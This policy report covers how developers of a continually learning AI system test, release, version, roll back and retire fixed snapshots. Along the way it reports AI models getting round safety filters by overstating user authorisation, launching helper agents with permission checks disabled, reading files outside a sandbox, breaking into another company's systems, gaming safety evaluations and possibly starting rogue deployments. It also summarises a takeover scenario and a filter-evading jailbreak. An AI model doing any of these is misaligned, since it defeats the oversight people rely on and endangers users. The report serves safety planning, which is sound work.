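Everyday use can reveal faults that tests missed. While monitoring staff use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model also occasionally started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. Anthropic considered its evidence about the alignment of Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less.

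A company can estimate how much use it needs. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the monitor notices a fraction d of these cases, and staff run u sessions a day. The chance of catching the fault at least once reaches 95% after about

t = 3/(p · d · u)

days. With 20,000 sessions a day and a monitor that notices half the cases, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions takes three days to catch. One that occurs once in 100,000 takes a month, and one that occurs once in a million takes ten months. Two weeks of internal use is therefore a good way to find fairly common faults and a poor way to find very rare ones. Improving the monitor until it notices every case would halve all these times.

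Adding more users doesn't help detect faults that develop slowly. If an agent starts cutting corners in the third week of a project, no number of two-week trials will show it.

Staff experience with the live system is only indirect evidence about the snapshot, so some staff have to switch to the snapshot, with the tools and filters outsiders will get.

Internal use also misses some faults. One of Anthropic's outside testers caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then found that Fable 5, which was already on sale, had used the same exploit. Months of use by staff and customers hadn't revealed the fault, so a longer wait might not have either. Because staff and customers use a model differently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the simulation based on employees' programming sessions mainly as a guide to risk inside the company.

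Internal use is itself risky, so some companies now begin it gradually. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, restricted access at first, and then made it widely available as a coding agent. The company's experience with internal use shaped the safeguards for customers.

### How long companies have waited in practice

The best-documented gap between internal use and release is for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, and published its system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues also give a gap of at least six weeks in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic never released this model to the general public. In a system card dated 9 June, 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview, it announced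 Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use.

Other gaps are known less precisely. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the public wouldn't get it for months. In 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built stronger protections. Some models are never released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two internal models that the company has no plans to release publicly.

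Limited releases have been shorter. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations that the US government had approved (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The wider release followed on 9 July 2026, 13 days after the government cleared the model (Callahan, *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*). Astra also went to a limited set of organisations first, but The Next Web (2026) expected most paying ChatGPT users to get it within days.

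These figures show how long companies have waited, and some of the waiting had nothing to do with testing. They also count from the first internal use, which is the wrong starting point for a live system because staff may have used CodeBot for three years before the developer takes a particular snapshot. The time since the cut-off determines how old the snapshot's knowledge is and how much the live system has changed since.

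### A timeline of 54 days

Suppose CodeBot's developer takes a snapshot every month and handles each one as follows. The lengths are illustrative, and no source recommends them. The last column assumes the live system keeps pace with the best AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

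| Days after the cut-off | Stage | Snapshot's lag at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Change keys and check for secrets | 0.2 points |
| 5 to 19 | The developer's own tests | 0.7 points |
| 19 to 40 | Outside testers | 1.5 points |
| 40 to 54 | Limited release | 2.1 points |

The release delay is 40 days, because the first customers get the snapshot when the limited release begins. Everybody else waits 54 days and gets a snapshot that is

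14 × 54/365 ≈ 2.1

points behind the live system. Internal use needs no stage of its own, since staff can work with the snapshot throughout the 35 days of testing. At the rates in the earlier example, that would reveal faults that occur about once in 117,000 sessions. Defenders can have the snapshot during the limited release.

A two-point lag is small, and most users would probably not notice it in ordinary work. According to Epoch AI, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points. On Anthropic's version of the index, which uses different tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5, and the margins of error overlapped.

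The lag keeps growing until the next snapshot arrives. With monthly releases, the version most people use is between 54 and 84 days old, so it is 2.1 to 3.2 points behind. The lag is also larger when the field is moving fast. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points on average. The closed models had therefore gained about 2 points a month. At that pace, a 54-day-old version would be about 3.5 points behind.

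The developer needs enough staff to review more than one snapshot at a time. If a new snapshot enters the process every 30 days and stays for 54, two are in progress for 24 days of each 30-day cycle and one for the other six. One testing team is still enough, because each snapshot needs it for only 14 days. But a three-week outside test every month may be too much for a small evaluation company.

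Suppose a quarter of the developer's own test rounds fail, and each failure means five days of repairs and a new 14-day round. The average number of failures per snapshot is 0.25/0.75, or one third, so failures add about 6 days on average and raise the typical total to 60 days. A developer who promises customers a new snapshot on the first of every month will feel pressure to pass a bad one, though skipping a month is safer.

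The plan gives outside testers only 15 business days, five fewer than is appropriate under the EU's Code. The developer can fix this without delaying the release by handing over the snapshot on day 12, halfway through its own tests. Starting all the tests on day 5 would shorten the whole process to 40 days, but outside testers would then spend up to two weeks on snapshots that the developer later rejects. The check for secrets should still come first, because the secrets must also be kept from outside testers.

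If the snapshot has dangerous new hacking abilities, two weeks of limited release may be far too short. Nine weeks passed between the announcements of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A nine-week limited release would extend the timeline to 103 days and increase the lag to about 4 points.

### What a narrow product can skip

A 54-day wait is about 259 times as long as Cursor's five-hour cycle. The difference is partly due to the product's purpose. Composer writes code, and programmers' reactions soon show whether a new version is worse at it. A product like this can use an A/B test instead of a limited release, and it doesn't need outside testers or a head start for defenders before each small update.

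These shortcuts are reasonable only while the updates stay small and somebody has recently reviewed a version in full. If Composer became good at breaking into other people's computers, it would no longer count as narrow for this purpose, whatever its customers used it for.

If a product releases a snapshot after only five hours, customers don't have enough time to change a password they have accidentally shown it, so the company has to filter secrets like this out before training.

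### The case against long delays

*Beware delaying public deployment*, published in mid-2026 on a blog run by the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that delaying a release can make the world less safe. The author calls the argument tentative and recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument starts from a scenario in which an AI system seizes power, either for its own ends or on behalf of a few people. A company first uses a model internally to do AI research. That model helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases to the public. The takeover might happen after the release, but the successor's goals depend on the model that built it, so anyone trying to prevent the takeover has to act while that earlier model is still in-house.

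According to this argument, once a company is considering the release of a system capable of taking over, a safety check is unlikely to stop it. The system may be able to appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to restrict it, or escape from the company. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful. In *AI 2027*, an internal model builds a misaligned successor in late 2027, and the company's leaders soon defer to it. A descendant of that successor kills off humanity in 2030, which the author regards as far too late to intervene.

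In this view, delaying release also does harm because it leaves the strongest AI in the hands of a few people and gives the public and governments less time to understand what is coming. It also keeps outside researchers from studying the model or using it to make other systems safer. The author doubts that sharing the model with a few partners achieves most of the benefits of release, and thinks Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

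The author acknowledges two main objections. The first is misuse, such as attacks with biological weapons. On misuse, the author concludes that delay probably helps in the short term, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and is likely, though not certain, to be harmful after that. The second is that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own AI research, or train their models on its answers. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

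The argument applies to any company with a live system, because such a company always has something better than what it sells. Its strength depends on the gap between the two, which is the speed of progress multiplied by the age of the public snapshot. A lag of 2 or 3 points leaves little room for a secret leap in ability, and regular snapshots give the public the steady series of small steps that the author wants. But a delay that is harmless today could become dangerous if the live system starts to speed up AI research, because the same 54 days would cover more progress. At three times the current pace, the public would be about 6 points behind on the day of release.

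### Three ways to answer it

**Disclosure without release.** A company can tell outsiders about an internal model without letting them use it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would explain why that use is safe, and its format would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice.

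METR has tested a version of this with independent assessors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use in-house. METR got access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). METR carried out a second assessment between August and October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes how developers could produce such evidence for the public. Secure AI Now's campaign piece *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls on Congress to require regular assessments of this kind, without giving companies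 the right to approve the final report.

That last condition matters because, in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The AI Frontiers version of *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes the fear that the most capable systems will become invisible to the public and policymakers. Disclosure addresses that fear well, but it doesn't spread the model's benefits or the power it brings. Reports on a live system would also need to be frequent, since a description from January might be badly out of date by June.

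**Review before internal use.** Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a clever misaligned model could do damage during training or testing. Axios reports that some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training. OpenAI's tests before the internal use of Astra are an in-house version of such a review.

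Checking a system before internal use is the most direct answer to the AI Futures argument, because according to that argument the danger lies in internal use. But a live system is already in internal use after its first day, so the developer would have to treat every update as a small internal release, with quick checks for each one and a pause in learning when a check fails. Pausing is possible in practice. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

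**A limit on the gap.** The strongest proposal is in a footnote to the AI Futures essay. It would have companies release models publicly before using them for internal AI research, at least once the models can do nearly all of that research, so that the public would never be behind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions that regulators might press companies to avoid a large gap, but doesn't propose a rule. Neither piece suggests a maximum size for the gap.

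A simple rule might let the public snapshot trail the live system by at most 3 points. At 14 points a year, the snapshot could then be at most 78 days old. The 54-day timeline with monthly releases would slightly exceed that limit, because each snapshot is 84 days old when its successor arrives. Releasing a snapshot every three weeks would meet the limit, as would freezing the live system for a week each month, which slows its progress. The danger of such a rule is that a developer who can do neither has to shorten the tests. A regulator could reduce this danger by letting the developer choose between releasing a new snapshot and pausing the live system.

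### What a delay buys when rivals are close

Most reasons to wait don't depend on what rivals sell. A snapshot that leaks a customer's password or deletes users' files does the same harm whatever other products are available. What rivals sell matters when the delay is meant to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers, because the delay stops working once attackers can get that ability elsewhere.

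The most relevant rivals are models with downloadable weights, since anyone can remove their safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

If CodeBot's snapshot matches the best public models at the cut-off, an open model will probably match its general ability after about 90 days and its hacking ability after 180 to 210. A 54-day delay is short enough to give defenders a real head start in both cases. The longer, 103-day delay makes sense only for hacking ability. A delay of more than about seven months would mostly keep the snapshot from law-abiding customers, because attackers could download an open model just as good.

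The head start is shorter if the ability isn't new. Suppose another company's public model has had the same hacking skill for four months. Open models should reach it in another two or three months, however long CodeBot's developer waits. If the other company's safeguards are weak, attackers may be able to use the skill even sooner.

These estimates describe the past year, and they depend partly on how long companies wait before release, which is the decision they are supposed to guide. Developers of open models can learn from the answers of closed ones, so if every leading company delayed its releases, open models might fall further behind. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. A company that waits alone can expect little effect, since developers of open models could still copy its rivals' models.

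Waiting alone is also expensive for a developer. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who points out that companies earn back much of the cost of training in the few months when a model is among the best available, and each week of delay shortens that period. The developer therefore has a strong motive to conclude that defenders no longer need protection. To guard against this bias, it can decide in advance which hacking tests an open model must pass before it considers the delay pointless, and run them on each new open model while it waits.

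## Releasing, identifying and withdrawing snapshots

After the wait, the developer must decide who gets the snapshot and in what form. AI companies already have routines for offering, naming and retiring fixed models, and most of these also work for snapshots. The advice below on rollback and users' data is mostly a proposal, because few companies have had to keep a released copy separate from an original that is still learning.

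### Forms of access

| Form of access | Who can use the snapshot | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own servers | Any customer | Yes, within hours or days |
| A partner's cloud service | The partner's customers | Yes, if the partner cooperates |
| Servers, for vetted users only | Organisations the company has approved | Yes, one organisation at a time if necessary |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | No |

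*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last row with two OpenAI models. OpenAI could replace a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with an earlier one because the model ran on its servers. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month. Removing an open model's files from a website makes the model harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

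People who download a snapshot can also switch off its filters and fine-tune away its refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences against such fine-tuning fail after several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its defences.

The checks before such a release must therefore be stricter. The developer should test for dangerous abilities with no filters and after hostile fine-tuning, and assume that everyone will have access to any abilities the tests reveal. Few developers do this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. A snapshot that might contain information that must stay secret permanently should remain on the developer's servers, since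 outsiders can search downloaded weights for as long as they like and compare them with every later release.

A live system has a further disadvantage here, because keeping a whole field of science out of the training data seems to protect an open model better than trying to remove the knowledge later. If CodeBot has already learned from its users how to exploit security holes, the developer can either release an open snapshot from an earlier checkpoint or withhold the weights.

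Some designs fall between running a model on the company's servers and letting customers download it. For example, a company can give customers most of the network and run the remaining layers itself. But attackers can easily reconstruct the part the company keeps if it is small, at least in the small models that researchers have studied. A company can also encrypt the weights so that customers can use them without reading them, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

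### One set of weights for two groups of users

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share the same weights but have different safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists, through which organisations can apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic keeps traffic on Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. The two versions perform almost identically where the safeguards seldom intervene. For example, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research.

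The split began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned to let some biologists use the model without the biology filters but with the hacking filters still on.

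Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI offers specially trained models at the upper level of Daybreak, its programme for security teams. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red requires separate approval and offers models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Anthropic's method requires less testing of snapshots, because one set of ability tests covers both groups, while a specially trained model needs its own. But with Anthropic's method, anyone who gets past the public version's filters reaches the full ability.

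### Release in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages over nine months in 2019. It published the weights of four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and looked for misuse between releases. Starting with the weakest version made sense because OpenAI couldn't withdraw the weights once it had published them.

When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can instead limit the model's features or the number of users. One proposal, from an online forum, is to offer a frontier model at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out long tasks). The company would find and fix problems during this narrow release, or give more access only to people it trusts or can monitor closely. The proposal's author considered this less important than most other safety measures because few releases are much more capable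 than existing models. Others pointed out that customers usually build their own scaffolding, though usage limits and monitoring can restrict it.

Most monthly snapshots differ only slightly in ability from the one before, but any of them may have become less cautious or learned a bad habit. A gradual release limits how many people such a change affects.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes suitable software, though it was designed for filters rather than models. Nobody can alter a version once it exists, several versions run side by side, and a router sends each customer's requests to one of them. A new version can start in shadow mode, where it processes real requests without affecting what customers get. The router then sends it a growing share of the traffic, or sends everyone back to the old version if something goes wrong. The same design would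 work for snapshots, but running two large models is much more expensive than running two filters.

Shadow mode is a good time to measure how often the old and new snapshots choose different outcomes for the same request. *RADE* recommends using a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed one, because a fixed set can't represent new kinds of use.

Suppose CodeBot has a million conversations a day, and the developer splits the two-week limited release from the earlier timeline into three steps. The last column gives the rarest fault with a 95% chance of occurring at least once.

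| Share of traffic | Days | Conversations | Rarest fault likely to occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 10% | 5 | 500,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 50% | 7 | 3.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

Limiting a snapshot to a small share of traffic reduces the harm that occurs while people react to a fault, though it doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed to detect one. If staff need six hours to confirm the problem and switch versions, the snapshot handles another 2,500 conversations at a 1% share, compared with 250,000 at full traffic.

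The developer should write the stopping rules before the first step. Reasonable ones would stop the release if:

- the snapshot causes serious harm even once, for example by deleting a user's files or revealing another customer's password
- a common fault rises by more than a set amount, compared with customers who are still using the old snapshot on the same days
- the monitoring itself fails

User approval shouldn't be enough to let a release continue, because users also liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. The router should randomly assign each customer as a whole to one version, so that nobody's version changes halfway through a project and the test group isn't made up of enthusiasts.

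Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If staff test the data five times as it accumulates, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Setting the chance for each test at about 1.6% brings the total back to 5%. For safety faults, the developer may prefer to accept the extra alarms, since a false alarm causes a delay of a few days and a missed fault may do far more harm. Ending a step early because the results look good is riskier, so each step needs a minimum number of conversations.

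### Names and fingerprints

Customers need to know which snapshot they are using, and pinned versions are the main way to ensure this. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model name never change. Older names include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version. Names since the Claude 4.6 generation have no date but are still pinned, so claude-opus-5 always refers to the same snapshot.

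Google offers aliases that move automatically to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced a new snapshot for this alias four times between May and August 2026, and it recommends a named model such as GPT-5.6 Sol for commercial products.

A developer could offer both a pinned name, such as codebot-2027-03, for customers who want stability and an alias, such as codebot-latest, for those who want the newest reviewed version. It should publish the knowledge cut-off separately, since the release date doesn't show how recent the snapshot's knowledge is. During a staged release the alias leads to two snapshots, so each answer should include the pinned name of the snapshot that produced it.

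A cryptographic hash can prove that two files are identical, which a shared name cannot. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight gives a completely different number. Anyone who downloads a snapshot can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the test report.

Customers who use the snapshot through a server can't do this because they never see the file. They can try to recognise a model by its answers, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that such checks are unreliable. Statistical tests on the text need many requests and still miss subtle substitutions.

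### What outsiders can verify

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), checked whether seven developers and six hosting companies provided a complete public link between the model in a safety report and the model customers get. None of the 13 did. Such a link would require a named version in the report, the same name in the service's responses, and a clear rule for when a change calls for new tests.

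The researchers also tested some services directly, in one case by sending the same prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Across their tests, behaviour varied over time, between hosts of the same DeepSeek model and between languages. They couldn't trace these differences to a particular cause without a public link to the evaluated version.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found much the same in a more detailed study of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers had dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. The name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 referred to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers could request gpt-5-2025-08-07, and nothing public connected the names. Anthropic came closest to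 making this connection, by stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest scores among several internal snapshots.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study measures what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't mean that a company tested the wrong model. A better system is possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return to exactly the same one.

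### Why the same weights can behave differently

A snapshot's behaviour can change even when the test report is perfectly linked to the weights, because the weights are only one part of the service.

A company can change a snapshot's system prompt at any time. Willison (2026) quotes a notice telling Claude about the government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which happened after Claude's training data ended. Such notices help keep a snapshot up to date, but they also change its answers.

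A new filter can block requests that the snapshot answered the day before. Hosts may also add their own filters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure filters OpenAI's models by default in ways that OpenAI's own service does not.

**Numerical precision.** Hosts often round a model's weights to save memory. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but another host, Groq, doesn't.

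**Routing and other software.** Anthropic once traced some complaints about Claude's quality to a bug that sent short requests to servers meant for very long ones. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image processing, which improved some answers without changing the model's name.

These differences can affect safety. An experiment described on an online forum in June 2026 sent the same 100 harmful requests to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's service and through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. Eleven AI graders typically judged 57% of the answers through OpenRouter harmful, compared with 12% of those through Google. The share of requests that the model explicitly accepted through OpenRouter then fell from 57% to 19% within twelve days, although the dated version name stayed the same. The experiment tested one model, mostly with one answer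 per request, and its results couldn't establish the cause.

A developer should keep a release record with the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the filter versions, the precision and the permitted tools. If any of them changes, it should rerun the quick check from the two-level review rule. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar public rule, under which a company would log every change to a component, update its documentation after measurable drift, and repeat the full evaluation if abilities or refusals change substantially.

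### Notice before retirement

A customer who has built a product around a pinned snapshot needs time to test its replacement. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and says that Fable 5.2 will stay available until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but may retire previews with only about two weeks' notice. It makes an exception for urgent safety or legal problems. In October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the notice didn't include a reason. Requests to a retired Google model typically return an error.

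Long notice periods are expensive when releases are monthly. If the developer announces each snapshot's retirement when its successor arrives, six months' notice means running seven versions at once, while 60 days' notice means running about three. A sensible compromise would be to choose one fully reviewed snapshot every six months for long-term support and retire the others quickly. The contract should let the developer withdraw any version immediately if it is dangerous.

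Hosts complicate retirement further by setting their own dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. That delay is harmless for an outdated model but unacceptable for a dangerous one, so the developer needs an agreement with every host about emergency withdrawals.

### Rolling back

Rollback is quick only if the previous snapshot is ready to run. The developer should keep it loaded on some servers for at least a few weeks after the new snapshot reaches full traffic, with enough spare machines to scale it up. The previous snapshot also needs its own prompt and filters.

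Switching back to the previous snapshot's weights doesn't remove any notes the faulty snapshot wrote to customers' memory stores. The previous snapshot will read those notes and may repeat the mistake. Each note should therefore carry the name of the snapshot that wrote it, so that the developer can hide the suspect ones. Customers who pinned the faulty snapshot will stay on it until the developer contacts them or disables it.

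Somebody must have the authority to act before the cause is clear. Let q be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm of leaving the snapshot in use during the investigation, and C the cost of a needless rollback. Rolling back is better on average if

qH > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(H + C).

If leaving a faulty snapshot in use would do ten times as much harm as switching away from it, a 9% chance that the fault is real is enough to justify the switch. The engineer on duty should be able to order the switch alone, at any hour, without asking the people responsible for sales. Restoring the snapshot should require the approval of the safety team that reviewed it.

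A government can also order a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models but kept its other models available.

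The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, moving users to an older model didn't remove this ability. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

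Anthropic and several partners are also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easily others could discover it. A developer could use the same criteria to decide whether a flaw calls for an immediate rollback or just a better filter.

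### When the live system has the same fault

Before choosing a remedy, testers should run the failing requests on both the previous snapshot and the live system, with the same prompt, tools and filters as the faulty snapshot. In urgent cases, the developer can roll back first and run these tests immediately after.

| Which systems fail? | Likely source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new snapshot | Training on the branch, or something the live system has since unlearned | Roll back and build a new copy |
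| The new snapshot and the live system | Something learned since the previous cut-off | Roll back, stop further releases and repair the live system |
| All three | Something older, or a shared filter or tool | Add a filter or withdraw every affected version |

In the middle case, staff are still using a faulty system. The developer should pause its learning, reduce its permissions and search the data record for the cause. The developer can then load a checkpoint from before the fault, or retrain the system to remove the fault and keep everything else it has learned since. Retraining is reasonable for a habit such as asking needless questions. For deception or unauthorised actions, loading the older checkpoint is safer, because retraining may only teach the system to hide the behaviour.

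With downloaded weights, the developer can only publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask websites to remove the old one.

### Keeping users' conversations out of the learner

Customers can change the next snapshot if the company adds their conversations to the live system's learning stream, even though the snapshot they are using stays fixed. One customer's secrets can then end up in the next snapshot, an attacker can poison the live system's training data through an ordinary account, and the live system trains on its own earlier mistakes.

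A simple model shows how a mistake can grow. Suppose the live system would pick up a bad habit in a share b of its answers without any data from snapshots, and a fraction g of the previous snapshot's rate comes back through users' conversations. After many releases the rate settles at

b/(1 − g).

With b at 1%, the rate settles at 2% if g is 0.5 and at 10% if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, as might happen with flattery that users reward, the habit keeps spreading until something else limits it.

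The safest policy is to keep these conversations out of training. Anthropic, for example, doesn't train new Claude models on business customers' traffic from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. It stores the traffic for 30 days to detect attacks and improve its safeguards, logs every time an employee looks at it, and then deletes it in almost all cases.

A company that wants to train on its customers' conversations can store them separately and screen them before use. It would select only conversations whose users have agreed, remove secrets, look for signs of poisoning, and label each conversation with the snapshot that produced it. It should also keep a random sample out of training so that testers can replay it with later snapshots.

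Conversations can also get back to the live system by accident. An engineer may paste a customer's failed session into the live CodeBot to find out what went wrong, or a customer may publish code that the snapshot wrote, which the live system later reads online. Staff can investigate customers' sessions with a frozen copy instead. For published code, the company can keep hashes of short passages from the snapshot's answers and have the trainer skip new material that matches many of them. That would catch exact copies, but not rewritten code.
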